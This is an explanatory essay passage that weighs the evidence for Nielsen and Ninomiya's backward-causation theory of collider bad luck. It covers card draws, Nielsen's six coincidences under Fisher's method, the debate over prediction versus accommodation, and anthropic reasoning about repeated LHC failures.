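Nielsen and Ninomiya's best argument for cards is that nobody knows f. They use −ln p, which is 13.8 for one card in a million, to measure how remarkable drawing the closing card would be. For an accident, they use the measure from their calculation of uncertain risks, and this measure falls as f becomes more uncertain. But −ln p measures how improbable the card is by luck, and it measures the support for the theory only if the theory makes the card practically certain.

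A fair comparison must average over the possible values of f on both hypotheses. Of the two equally credible engineers, the first puts f at 1 in 100 and the second at one in a million. Let p be one in a million. Under the theory, the closing card has an even chance if the second engineer is right, but a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 if the first is right. The average is 25%, compared with one in a million by luck, so the card supports the theory by a factor of 250,000.

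An accident supports the theory by a factor of only 150, because the average probability of an accident is 75% if the theory is true and 1 in 200 under the chance hypothesis. People can revise f upwards after an accident, but nothing they learn about the machine will change the odds of drawing a card. So cards can be much better evidence than accidents when f is uncertain, even though the two are equally good when f is known.

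This calculation assumes that f has a fixed, unknown value that the future can't influence. Nielsen and Ninomiya make the same assumption when they average the ratio p:f over the possible values of f. The assumption is reasonable if the engineers disagree about how a type of joint behaves. But they may instead disagree because neither knows whether this machine contains a bad joint. Some possible histories contain one, and under the theory, those in which it stops the collider are more probable. Influence from the future could then make the joint bad in the first place.

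The theory now divides its probability between the card and every possible bad joint. Averaging over the two engineers' estimates before applying the theory gives an f of about 1 in 200. The theory then gives the card a probability of only 1 in 5,000. The card and an accident each support the theory by a factor of about 200, so the card is no longer stronger evidence than an accident.

CERN faced both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knew exactly how reliable such joints were or what condition each of the 10,000 in the tunnel was in. Drawing a card would probably have given somewhat better evidence than the 2008 accident, but knowing the card's odds doesn't remove the need to estimate f.

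### Whether CERN would obey

The experiment also depends on whether CERN would obey the closing card if it were drawn. Carroll notes in *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!* that the physicists would have to be very sincere in their promise to do so. If they would run the collider anyway, the card would not prevent any Higgs particles from being produced, and the theory would give it no more than its ordinary chance of coming up. If the chance that they would keep the promise is one in ten, and f is also one in ten, the card's support for the theory falls from a factor of 10 to about 1.9.

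The game resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Because the money is already in place, taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet players who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000.

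In the card game, influence from the future corresponds to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and the closing card, a way to avoid a disaster with little harm, corresponds to the million dollars. The physicists must decide whether to obey the card after it has been drawn. If the theory is true and p is larger than f, those who are prepared to give up their collider will probably draw the closing card, and those who plan to ignore it will probably have an accident.

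The player in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor is reliable, but the physicists don't know whether the future influences anything. An ordinary card would give the physicists no reason to close the collider as a precaution, and a closing card would give them a good reason only if it made the theory probable enough.

### A draw every week

Stewart (2007), in *An iterated search for influence from the future*, doubted that physicists would close the LHC forever because of a card, and expected them to say that they "didn't really mean it". He therefore analysed a version in which they draw a new card at the start of each period, such as a week, and a stop card keeps the machine idle for that period only. The sequence of running and idle weeks would form a record that anyone could check for signs of influence from the future.

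In his numerical example, the chance that a breakdown in the outside world, such as a war, ends the whole project is 0.0002 each week. If the project survives and the card allows a run, an accident wrecks the machine with the same probability. Either event alone would happen about once a century. The Higgs particles produced in each successful week of running multiply the weight of a history by 0.9.

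If the pack contains no stop cards, the collider runs every week, and with ordinary luck it would run for about 48 years on average before something stopped it. With the 0.9 factor, something stops it after about ten weeks. Over a hundred weeks of running, the factor reduces a history's weight nearly 40,000-fold.

Running the machine less often could be more dangerous for everyone else. If the cards allow a run in only 4% of weeks, the project lasts about 238 weeks, and a war or similar outside breakdown is 25 times as likely to end it as an accident, because the machine has few chances to break. The average wait until the next outside breakdown is about 430 weeks, compared with 2,510 if the machine runs every week. With weekly runs, half the projects end in an accident, after which the risk of war returns to its ordinary level.

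The cards drawn would provide almost no evidence about the theory. If half the cards are stop cards, the project ends after about 20 weeks on Stewart's figures. Until then, if the theory is true, about 53% of the weeks are idle instead of 50%. When the project ends in an accident, the last card must have allowed a run, which removes part of this excess. On average, the record contains only a third of a stop card more than expected by chance, while luck typically shifts the count by about two cards in either direction.

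A larger effect would not solve the problem. If running were penalised more heavily, stop cards would be more common, but the project would also end sooner and leave a shorter record. Stewart proves that the average shift is always less than one card, whatever the mixture of cards in the pack. He calls this "statistical cosmic censorship" and conjectures that it is common in theories with this kind of backward causation.

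His result doesn't apply in the same way to Nielsen and Ninomiya's single draw. The average number of closing cards still can't rise by more than one, but if f is small enough, the average can rise from one in a million to nearly one, which would be obvious. A card that closes the collider forever prevents all its future Higgs particles, whereas a weekly stop card prevents only that week's. In the weekly game, a war or an accident is a much more effective way to avoid Higgs particles than any number of stop cards.

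The strongest evidence from the weekly game would be how soon it ended. If half the cards in the pack are stop cards, the chance that the game ends within 20 weeks is about 0.6% given only the ordinary risks and 64% if the theory is true, so an end that early would support the theory by a factor of more than 100. But Stewart points out that people who had thought the ordinary risks were higher would be unimpressed.

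## Nielsen's count of coincidences and the odds of one in 30,000

Without a card draw to rely on, Nielsen looked for support in facts that physicists already knew. In his 2014 paper on influence from the future, he estimated how likely each of six coincidences would be if there were no such influence. He multiplied the six probabilities and concluded that such good agreement would occur by chance only once in about 30,000 cases. He called the count optimistic but thought it gave reason to take the possibility of such influence seriously.

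Most of the coincidences depend on a broader version of the theory. The Higgs field fills all of space, and a Higgs particle is a ripple in it. In the broader version, a history is less probable when the square of the field, summed over all of space and time, is larger. Nielsen (2011), in *Complex Action Support from Coincidences of Couplings*, also assumed that this rule could adjust some constants of nature, such as particle masses, as well as how the universe began.

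### The six coincidences

| Coincidence | Nielsen's estimate of its chance by accident | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic rays become scarcer near the energy at which they start to make many Higgs particles | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The masses of the electron and the light quarks fit a formula | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 |
| The Higgs field has about the strength that makes its average square smallest | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400 |
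| The binding energy of atomic nuclei is low | 1 in 2 | 1 in 800 |
| Colliders that make Higgs particles have had bad luck | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A prediction about the top quark or the Higgs mass came true | 1 in 7 | 1 in 28,000 |

The first coincidence concerns the knee, the bend in the cosmic-ray spectrum at about 2 × 10¹⁵ electronvolts (eV). The knee is within one or two powers of ten of the threshold for making Higgs particles. Physicists have studied cosmic rays over 19 powers of ten in energy, so Nielsen gives the match a chance of 1 in 10. But the threshold isn't sharp. Nielsen put it at 1.8 × 10¹⁴ eV in 2010 and, using a different definition, 20 times higher a year later, at 3.6 × 10¹⁵ eV. The range of 19 powers of ten also makes the match look less likely, because it starts at a few electronvolts. Starting at a billion electronvolts, where plots of the spectrum usually begin,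 makes the chance closer to 1 in 5.

The formula for the masses comes from a problem with neutrons. The Higgs field is slightly weaker around a quark or an electron, in proportion to the particle's mass, and the affected region shrinks if the particle moves fast. A neutron decays into a proton, an electron and a nearly massless particle that Nielsen ignores. If the neutron changed the total by more or less than its decay products do, the most probable history would contain almost nothing but neutrons, or hardly any. The real world has plenty of both, so the two effects must be equal. A neutron has a down quark where a proton has an up quark, which gives

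m_e = L × (m_d² − m_u²) / E

Here m_e, m_d and m_u are the masses of the electron, the down quark and the up quark, E is the average energy of a quark inside a proton, and L is a correction of about 2 for variations in the quarks' speed. Rearranged, this is

√(m_d² − m_u²) = √(E × m_e / L)

In 2010 Nielsen got 6.41 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV) for the right-hand side of this formula, while the measured quark masses gave between 3.16 and 5.01 MeV for the left. He still considered the relation a success, because in its first form it gave the electron's mass to within 40%. In 2011 and 2014 he divided by L instead of its square root and got 3.81 MeV, just inside a new measured range of 3.73 to 4.77. With the square root restored, the same inputs give 5.9 MeV. Even the heaviest down quark and the lightest up quark he allows would give only 5.5 MeV for the left-hand side. The close agreement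 he counted as 1 in 4 therefore results from an algebraic slip.

The third coincidence would explain why the Higgs field's strength in empty space is about 17 powers of ten below the natural scale of gravity. Nielsen argues that the average square of the field is smallest when the strength of its interaction with the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, is about 1. This strength changes very slowly with energy, so even a modest change in it corresponds to an enormous change in energy scale. He can't calculate the required strength precisely, and claims agreement only to within one or two powers of ten out of 17.

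Nuclei raise the same problem as neutrons. If binding protons and neutrons changed the total, nearly all or nearly none of them should be bound. Nielsen infers that binding should have little effect on the energy of the quarks. He points out that the binding energy is at most 8.8 MeV per particle, less than a quarter of their energy of motion. He predicts only that this energy should be small, so 1 in 2 is a reasonable estimate of the odds.

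The factor of 7 is confusing because Nielsen takes it from one prediction and then attributes it to another. It comes from his multiple point principle, which says that empty space has several possible states with the same energy density. He and his colleagues used the principle to predict that the top quark's interaction has a strength of 1.02, to within 14%, or about one part in seven. Nielsen says that this may not be a new success if the count already includes the scale of the Higgs field. He still multiplies by 7, but describes the factor as the successful prediction of the Higgs mass, for which he had just calculated odds of 1 in 36 or 1 in 200.

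### Combining the six probabilities

Each of Nielsen's figures is roughly a p-value, the chance of a match at least as close as the one he found. The product of several p-values is not itself a p-value, as with the wards in Lucia de Berk's case, but Ronald Fisher's method converts it into one.

If only chance is at work, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Take two independent p-values, u and v, and ask how often their product is x or less. If u is below x, any v will do, which contributes a probability of x. If u is larger, v must be no more than x/u. Adding up these cases gives

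P(uv ≤ x) = x + ∫ₓ¹ (x/u) du = x × (1 − ln x)

Two p-values of 1 in 10 have a product of 1 in 100, but the chance of a product that small is 0.056, or 1 in 18. Many other pairs would have looked just as impressive, such as 1 in 50 with 1 in 2. For k p-values, repeating the argument gives

P = x × [1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!], where a = −ln x

For Nielsen's six factors, x is 1/28,000 and a is 10.24. The bracket comes to 1,639, so the combined p-value is about 0.06, or 1 in 17. Nielsen regarded the first four factors, whose product is 1 in 800, as better than 3-sigma evidence, but Fisher's method gives them a combined p-value of 1 in 10.

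Each extra coincidence makes the product of the p-values smaller, even if that coincidence is worthless as evidence. If six p-values arise purely by chance, their product is below 1 in 290 half the time.

Multiplying the six separate chances would have been correct if Nielsen had named the coincidences in advance and specified how close each match had to be. But he chose the margins after seeing the results. If the knee had been three powers of ten from the threshold, he could have entered it as a 1 in 3 chance instead of a failure.

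A defender could also treat the six figures as likelihood ratios, which do multiply when the evidence is independent. But a coincidence that had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring by luck raises the theory's odds tenfold only if the theory makes it practically certain. Nielsen concedes that his theory would have done better if there were no cosmic rays above the knee. He also had to assume that the constants of nature were adjustable before he could derive most of the matches.

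### Other coincidences he could have counted

Nielsen left the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, out of his count because his theory alone doesn't predict its value. The constant is about 100 powers of ten smaller than a simple estimate suggests, a coincidence he valued at 1 in 230 by switching to natural logarithms. He also left out arguments from string theory, wormholes and the difficulty of avoiding infinities in theories of gravity, to which he gave no numbers. The table shows how the total depends on such choices.

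| What goes into the count | Product | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's six | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 17 |
| The same six, with the quark formula entered as a complete miss | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 8 |
| The Higgs mass at 1 in 36 in place of the 7 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 46 |
| The Higgs mass at 1 in 200 in place of the 7 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Nielsen's six and the cosmological constant | 1 in 6.4 million | 1 in 200 |
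| The Higgs mass at 1 in 200 and the cosmological constant | 1 in 184 million | 1 in 2,000 |

In the second row, the quark formula stays in the count with a p-value of 1, because a count that includes only the matches will always look impressive.

Fisher's method doesn't correct for choosing which coincidences to report. That correction requires something like a trials factor. Suppose someone makes 13 comparisons with no theory behind them, keeps the six best matches and multiplies their p-values. The typical product is about 1 in 32,000, close to Nielsen's 1 in 30,000. His 2014 paper lists 17 arguments, though most are not numerical, and he had considered others. In 2011 he suggested that the theory might predict whether countries would give up nuclear power, depending on whether fresh fuel or waste reduced the Higgs field more.

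Nielsen gave the colliders' bad luck a chance of at most 1 in 5. If the SSC had the same 38% chance of ending early as other major Energy Department projects, and the LHC had a 10% chance of an early breakdown, the chance that at least one would run into trouble was 44%. The bad luck therefore contributes a factor of about 2 to the odds, not 5. Neither figure accounts for the LHC's success after its repair, which is the most serious omission.

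The LHC's later output outweighs all the coincidences Nielsen counted. Even if those coincidences supported the theory by a factor of 28,000, the odds would still favor chance over the version with a critical number of 300,000 Higgs particles by about 2 × 10⁴² to 1.

### Why a prediction seems to be worth more

Three of Nielsen's coincidences began as objections. The existence of both neutrons and protons seemed to refute the theory, as did that of both bound and unbound particles. He cited the knee in reply to Ellis's objection about cosmic rays. In each case he found a way for the theory to fit what physicists already knew, then counted the fit in its favour.

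Many philosophers would give such evidence less weight than a successful prediction, a view called predictivism. William Whewell championed it in the nineteenth century. He thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Barnes recounts the standard example in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disk, which seemed absurd. Another scientist, Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

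Patrick Maher revived the debate with *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). In his example, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the jumbled results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now have the same hypothesis, and it fits the same 99 tosses, yet most people would trust only the second person about the last toss.

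They would be right to trust the predictor more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if only one person in a trillion could reliably foresee coin tosses, the odds that the predictor is such a person would now be about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The first person has shown no such ability, since anyone can copy down results. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people then seem about equally trustworthy, because the pattern is obvious to anyone who has watched. Prediction has an advantage in Maher's case because it reveals a connection between the tosses that nobody can see in the results themselves.

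Roger White makes a similar argument by comparing a theorist's reliability to an archer's aim. A theory's fit with the data is some evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit. White thinks theories that weren't designed to fit would keep this advantage even for someone who knew all the evidence scientists have, because scientists are never certain how reliable their own standards are.

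Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober are wary of accommodation for a different reason, which is that it risks overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a sufficiently complicated curve can pass through nearly every point on a graph. Such a curve follows the errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it predicts new points badly. Douglas and Magnus (2013) explain in *State of the field* that someone whose curve successfully predicts new data has probably not overfitted the old data.

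Hitchcock and Sober use a rule by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed that one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by calculating

ln P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. An extra one is worth including only if it raises the logarithm by more than 1, which means making the data more than 2.7 times as probable.

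The bad-luck theory adds one such quantity to the chance hypothesis, the critical number of Higgs particles, M. Given the Energy Department's record, the SSC's cancellation can support the theory by a factor of at most 2.6, and no choice of M raises that appreciably when the colliders' whole history is included. This is slightly too small to justify adding M under Akaike's rule. If the SSC had only a one in ten chance of failing, the best choice of M would give a factor of nearly 9, which would be enough. Akaike derived his rule for much larger sets of data, so this is only a rough guide.

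### Whether timing matters in itself

John Stuart Mill answered Whewell that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not be moved by them. John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Keynes thought that someone who proposes a theory before the evidence comes in usually has other grounds for it, and that people mistake the support from those grounds for a benefit of prediction itself. In his view, a theory that was only a guess gains no support from having been proposed early.

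Colin Howson expressed this in terms of priors. Suppose that two theories start out equally probable. One predicts a result outright, while the other has an adjustable number that someone sets to match the result. The second theory with that setting has a lower prior than the second theory in general, because the number could have had other values. The first theory is therefore ahead after the result, but only because of the priors. Physicists do the same thing when they divide the prior of a new particle among its possible masses.

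Predictivism also makes the support for a theory depend on what its author knew or intended. Barnes notes that scientists judging a theory often have no idea about either, and many philosophers think it absurd that they should need to know. Accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is not always suspect either. Howson imagines someone who draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among those drawn. The data strongly support this conclusion even though the person built it to fit the data.

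John Worrall offers the most useful way of telling good accommodation from bad. Scientists used the pattern of light and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of its light. The pattern supports a wave theory with that wavelength only if there are other reasons to believe that light is a wave, and it doesn't support the wave theory itself. But a fact that follows from a theory's central claim supports that claim, however old the fact is. For example, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky was known in antiquity, but it supports the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun because it follows naturally from it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that, on Maher's own account, whether the theory or the evidence came first has no scientific significance.

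Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, also denies that prediction has any general advantage. He points out that scientists make many attempts over a long time in a competitive field, so some false theories will have striking successes. Maher's predictor would be much less impressive if 2⁹⁹ people had each submitted a different sequence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most predictivists now hold only that a successful prediction is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory with few adjustable parts. Peter Lipton, for example, argued that scientists who know the answer may force a theory to fit it without noticing that they are making the theory worse. When some things gained weight as they burned, believers in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, said that it had negative weight. Whether a theory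 came before the evidence is a useful clue when outsiders can't examine how someone arrived at the theory. It is less useful for Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, because they explained their reasons for each assumption in print.

### The problem of old evidence

Bayes' rule may seem to give known facts no weight at all. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. For a single theory, the rule is

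P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

Physicists regard an oddity in Mercury's orbit as excellent evidence for Einstein's general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades before he proposed the theory. The SSC's cancellation in 1993 also came before the theory it might support, which physicists proposed in 2007. Neither could count as evidence if knowing that E happened meant giving it a probability of 1 whether or not T is true. P(E | T) and P(E) would then both be 1, so P(T | E) would equal P(T).

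Howson replied that one should use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing E. For the SSC, the 38% failure rate of other major projects is a reasonable estimate of the chance of cancellation for someone who hasn't heard what Congress did.

It can be hard to say what else such a person would believe. Nielsen and Ninomiya added magnetic monopoles to their theory because the ISR had worked well. Someone who didn't know about the ISR would have had to divide the theory's prior between versions in which every large accelerator is at risk and versions in which only Higgs machines are. The ISR's success eliminates the first group and leaves the second with only its own share of the prior. Howson's reply thus penalizes the theory for the monopoles regardless of when anyone thought of them.

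### The SSC and the 2008 accident

The SSC's cancellation came before the theory and the LHC's accident came after it, so a simple predictivist would give the accident more weight. If Maher and White are right, the cancellation is no evidence that Nielsen and Ninomiya have a reliable way of finding true theories, because they already knew about it (they thank colleagues for discussions about the SSC in their 2007 paper). The accident is slight evidence that they do, but it was only one success, with a chance of perhaps one in ten, whereas Maher's predictor predicted 99 tosses correctly.

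Worrall's approach nearly reverses this. He asks whether a theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, not whether the theorist knew it. Nielsen and Ninomiya singled out the Higgs and chose bad luck over good for reasons that did not depend on the SSC, so its cancellation can support the theory's central claim. But Nielsen later used the 2008 accident to set M at 300,000. For that version of the theory, the accident is like the bands from the sodium lamp, and supports it only if we have independent reason to believe the bad-luck theory.

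Who is right makes very little difference. With M at 300,000, the cancellation supports the theory by a factor of at most 2.6 and the accident by about 2.3. The combined factor is 6 for someone who accepts both in full and 1 for someone who rejects both. Even a factor of 6 leaves a theory with a prior of one in a million improbable, and the evidence against it from the LHC's success far outweighs that factor.

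The two sides also agree about that success. Evidence counts against a theory that made it extremely improbable, whether or not the theory's author expected the evidence. The LHC's long run also refuted Nielsen and Ninomiya's 2007 prediction, so it cancels any evidence the accident had given that they were reliable predictors.

Before the upgraded collider starts, a supporter who wanted evidence that both sides would accept could choose a value of M that makes the collider likely to fail. If it then failed, the theory would have predicted the failure in Maher's sense, and Worrall could not object that anyone had used the failure to set M.

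## Whether repeated failures would show that a working collider kills everyone

If the upgraded collider kept failing, Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory would have a rival, the hypothesis that a working collider destroys the world. If that hypothesis were true, any survivors would have seen only failures, even though nothing had interfered with the collider. This would be a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

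In *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth* (Uehiro Centre), Anders Sandberg traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec suggested that if people tried many times to start an accelerator and something stopped it every time, the machine might be deadly. For example, it might cause vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys the Earth at once.

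The idea is usually combined with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. A deadly machine would then kill people only in the branches where it works. In *Many Worlds and Oracles*, May (2002) also credits Moravec, and reprints his own spoof news report from 1994. In it, Russian mathematicians break a code by guessing the prime factors of a huge number, and detonate all the nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union after any wrong guess. Still alive, they hold a press conference and boast of an unbroken record.

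Sandberg points out that such schemes work only if the deadly device fails much less often than the lucky outcome occurs. Suppose that one guess in 10¹⁰⁰ is right and that the weapons fail one time in a million. Survivors with a wrong answer then outnumber those with the right answer by 10⁹⁴ to 1. Most survivors of a deadly collider would likewise be alive because of an ordinary breakdown, which has probability f.

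### Thirteen failures or thirty

The day after the 2008 accident, Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* how many times the collider would have to fail before people should consider this explanation. He adapted an exercise he had learned from Jaynes, in which you say how many heads in a row would convince you that a coin is fixed. Your answer shows how improbable you thought a fixed coin was beforehand.

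A commenter, Z. M. Davis, put the prior odds that a working collider would destroy the Earth at one to a billion, and gave a safe collider a one in five chance of failing. If the collider is lethal, anyone still alive is certain to have seen it fail. On this reasoning, each failure multiplies the odds that the collider is lethal by five. Twelve failures multiply them by 244 million. A thirteenth brings the total to 1.22 billion, which makes a lethal collider slightly more probable than a safe one.

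Sandberg's estimate was 30 unrelated failures. He made some allowance for foul play, but simpler assumptions give the same number. With f at one half and a prior of one in a billion, 29 failures multiply the odds by 537 million and 30 multiply them by 1.07 billion, which takes them just past even. In his essay for the Uehiro Centre, he put the chance that anything beyond "recalcitrant hardware" was at work at about two in a billion, which is also the result of these assumptions after one failure.

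Yudkowsky later considered failures that each had a known 50% chance of occurring naturally. He wrote that after 20 in a row he would feel a strong impulse to bet on another, in a passage quoted in the discussion of his follow-up post, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, this suggests a prior of about one in a million.

| Prior of a lethal collider | Failures needed if f is 1/2 | If f is 1/5 | If f is 1/10 |
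|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 13 | 9 |

The commenters disagreed widely about the prior. One proposed about 1 in 1,000, because a few physicists had described ways a collider might produce stable black holes, and he guessed that minority views in science prove right about that often. Another replied that there could be more than a thousand incompatible theories of this kind, and they can't all have a probability of 1 in 1,000. But a prior of one in a billion may be too low, given how often Ord and colleagues expect calculations to be flawed.

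The numbers in the table also assume that everyone knows f and that the failures are independent. A commenter on the follow-up post doubted both, and recalled that Edison had tried a vast number of filaments before he found one that worked. Those failures showed that a light bulb was hard to make, not that it was dangerous. Suppose that nobody has any idea how reliable the collider is, and that every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The chance that a safe collider fails n times in a row is then

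∫₀¹ fⁿ df = 1/(n + 1)

Thirteen failures now have a probability of 1 in 14, so they multiply the odds that a working collider is lethal by only 14, instead of 1.22 billion. It would take about a billion failures to raise a prior of one in a billion to even odds.

More ordinary explanations would also make every attempt fail. Commenters suggested a basic design flaw and a secret group of saboteurs, and one commenter considered the saboteurs more probable beforehand than a lethal collider. If such a flaw has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a lethal collider has a prior of 1 in a billion, the flaw starts out a million times as probable. Each failure multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change. After thirteen failures, the probability of a lethal collider would still be only about one in a million.

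### Counting the branches without survivors

The published estimates depend on the more basic assumption that a lethal collider makes a failure certain. Suppose there are 1,000 branches of the world and f is one in five.

| What happens | Branches if the collider is lethal | Branches if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| It fails and people live | 200 | 200 |
| It works and people live | 0 | 800 |
| It works and everyone dies | 800 | 0 |

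If we count only branches with survivors, a failure has a probability of 1 with a lethal collider and 200/1,000 with a safe one, so it favours a lethal collider by 5 to 1. But people look at a broken collider in exactly 200 branches either way. The two calculations use different likelihoods:

P(failure | alive, lethal) / P(failure | alive, safe) = 1/f

P(alive and failure | lethal) / P(alive and failure | safe) = f/f = 1

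The second ratio is based on everything the survivors know, including that they are alive. By this ratio, the failure gives them no evidence about whether the collider is lethal.

A commenter called simon found the mistake in the first calculation. Davis adjusts the odds for the failure but not for survival. It is legitimate to take survival into account first and the failure second, but both have to change the odds. If the collider is lethal, only one branch in five still has people in it, so being alive divides the odds of a lethal collider by five. The failure then multiplies them by five, returning them to their original value.

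A comment on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* makes the point without probabilities: being a bomb does not make a device less likely to go off. It does not make the device more likely to break down either. Suppose a crew on Mars, safe from whatever the collider does, watches it fail. The crew should learn nothing about whether the collider is lethal, since it had the same chance of failing either way. If people on Earth should become five times as confident that it is lethal, they would disagree with the crew even though both know the same facts about the machine.

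Yudkowsky noticed another odd consequence of counting only survivors. The accident happened before the first planned collisions, so everyone would have been alive that day with or without it, and it couldn't yet count as evidence. It would count once the date of the planned collisions had passed. But if people know in September that a broken collider will stay idle until after that date, they learn nothing new when the date comes, and nobody is in danger that day. The survivors' rule would still multiply the probability that a working collider is lethal by five overnight. Yudkowsky asked how people could foresee such a change of mind without being able to make it at once.

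In contrast, the bad-luck theory does raise the probability of a failure, without endangering anyone. Failures would support it more than the lethal-collider theory, although Sandberg writes that the two explanations would look the same. If the bad-luck theory makes failure certain and f is one in five, thirteen failures favour it over a lethal collider by 1.22 billion to 1.

The difference also matters for what to do after a long run of failures. Yudkowsky asked whether, after 100 failures, one should keep the machine ready and fire it only after an event such as nuclear terrorism or an economic crash. Survivors would then rarely remember such a disaster. The commenter Yvain imagined ten branches, one of which suffers a major terrorist attack. If the collider is lethal and CERN fires it after the attack, everyone in that branch dies. People in the other nine branches are no better off, because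 they were never going to be attacked, and the policy has not prevented the attack in the tenth. If the bad-luck theory were true instead, the plan might prevent the attack, because an attack would lead to the production of Higgs particles, which would make any history containing the attack less probable.

The commenter simon also argued that the survivors' rule gives its users no reason to fear a lethal collider. If being alive doesn't change the probability that the collider is lethal, then by Bayes' rule a lethal collider doesn't change the probability of being alive. Yudkowsky replied that what people should expect to see is separate from how much they value each outcome. Someone could be certain of seeing a failure and still care about the branches where everyone had died. Caring about those branches is a reason not to run the machine, but it doesn't explain why survival should be as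 probable with a lethal collider as with a safe one.

### The last prisoner

Benya Fallenstein, who agreed with simon, offered an example without colliders or branches. Guards put 10,000 people in a prison. Each morning they pick nine tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away. Some prisoners think the guards release the people they take, while others think the guards execute them. On the fourth morning the guards take nine of the last ten. What should the remaining prisoner believe?

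Fallenstein concluded that the last prisoner has learned nothing about their fate, because any given prisoner had one chance in 10,000 of being left until last, whether the guards executed or released the others. Treating the last prisoner as a person picked at random from those still alive seems to favour execution by 10,000 to 1. If the guards execute people, the last prisoner is the only one of the 10,000 still alive, so a person picked at random is certain to be in prison. If they release people, all 10,000 are alive and only one is still in prison, so the chance is one in 10,000.

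Each side relies on a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a group of observers called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the prison, release leaves 10,000 times as many living people as execution does. Self-indication therefore favours release by 10,000 to 1, which exactly cancels the result of self-sampling.

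The second column below shows the likelihood ratio for execution over release. The third shows the likelihood ratio for a lethal collider over a safe one, assuming that all 1,000 branches exist.

| Rule | Last prisoner | Collider failure with f at 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among people still alive | 10,000 | 5 |
| The same, with self-indication | 1 | 1 |
| Self-sampling among everyone alive at the start | 1 | 1 |

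Yudkowsky said he was using roughly Bostrom's approach, self-sampling without self-indication. He added that he knew it was wrong but had nothing better. The economist Robin Hanson at first thought one could simply use Bayes' rule to decide when failures supported the explanation. After reading the comments, he sided with simon and Fallenstein, partly because he already accepted self-indication.

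That assumption has a consequence that Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Anyone who accepts self-indication has to agree with the philosopher. Bostrom finds the philosopher's conclusion absurd and rejects self-indication.

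A similar dispute concerns the Sleeping Beauty problem. Philosophers and others have published roughly 100 articles on it, by Winkler's count in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*. In the problem, researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. When she wakes, how probable is heads? Self-sampling among her wakings gives 1/2, because she was sure to wake at least once either way. Adding self-indication gives 1/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings. *Are coincidences clues about missed disasters?* argues that one's answer to this problem determines whether strange coincidences are signs of narrowly avoided catastrophes.

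The last row of the table gives a way to reject the collider argument without using self-indication, so the connection is looser than that. Anyone the collider killed was also an observer before dying. If the reference class includes everyone alive when the collider was due to start, one person in five sees it fail and lives, whether or not it is lethal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post suggested that the whole argument confuses an observer's survival with their existence, since people who die have still existed.

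Self-sampling among survivors also gives unstable answers. Suppose guards execute people in 500 prisons and release people in 500 others, and no prisoner knows which kind they are in. Each prison has one last prisoner, so if all 1,000 last prisoners conclude that their guards are executioners, half of them are wrong. Self-sampling among all the living people from these prisons gives the right answer, because they include 500 last prisoners from each kind of prison. But if there is only one prison, and its guards chose their policy by tossing a coin, the same method gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that the guards are executioners. Adding 999 prisons that have no effect on the prisoner shouldn't make such a difference.

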